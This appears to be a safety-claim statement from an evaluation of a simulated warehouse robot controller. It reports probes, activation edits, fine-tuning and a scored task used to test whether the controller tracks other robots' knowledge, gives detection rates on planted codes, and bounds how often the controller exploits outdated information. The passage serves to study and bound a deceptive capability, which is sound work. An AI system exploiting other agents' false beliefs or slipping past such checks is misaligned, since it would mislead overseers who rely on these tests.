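> In the simulated warehouses where version 4 of the controller trained, we found no sign that it tracks what other robots have or haven't seen. We used linear and nonlinear probes, edits to its internal activity, fine-tuning on 200 rounds, and a task in which such tracking would have raised its score. Together, these tests found planted codes in 18 of 20 control networks (90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%) and wrongly reported a code in 1 of 20 networks that had none. In 300 independent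 trials in the same warehouses, the controller never exploited another robot's outdated information, so we are 95% confident that it does so in fewer than about 1% of such situations. The controller does predict how other robots move, and this statement doesn't cover harms that require only such predictions. The statement no longer applies if anyone retrains the controller, gives it a longer memory or records of human behavior, connects it to a language model, or uses it outside these warehouses, or if a new method finds planted codes that our tests missed.
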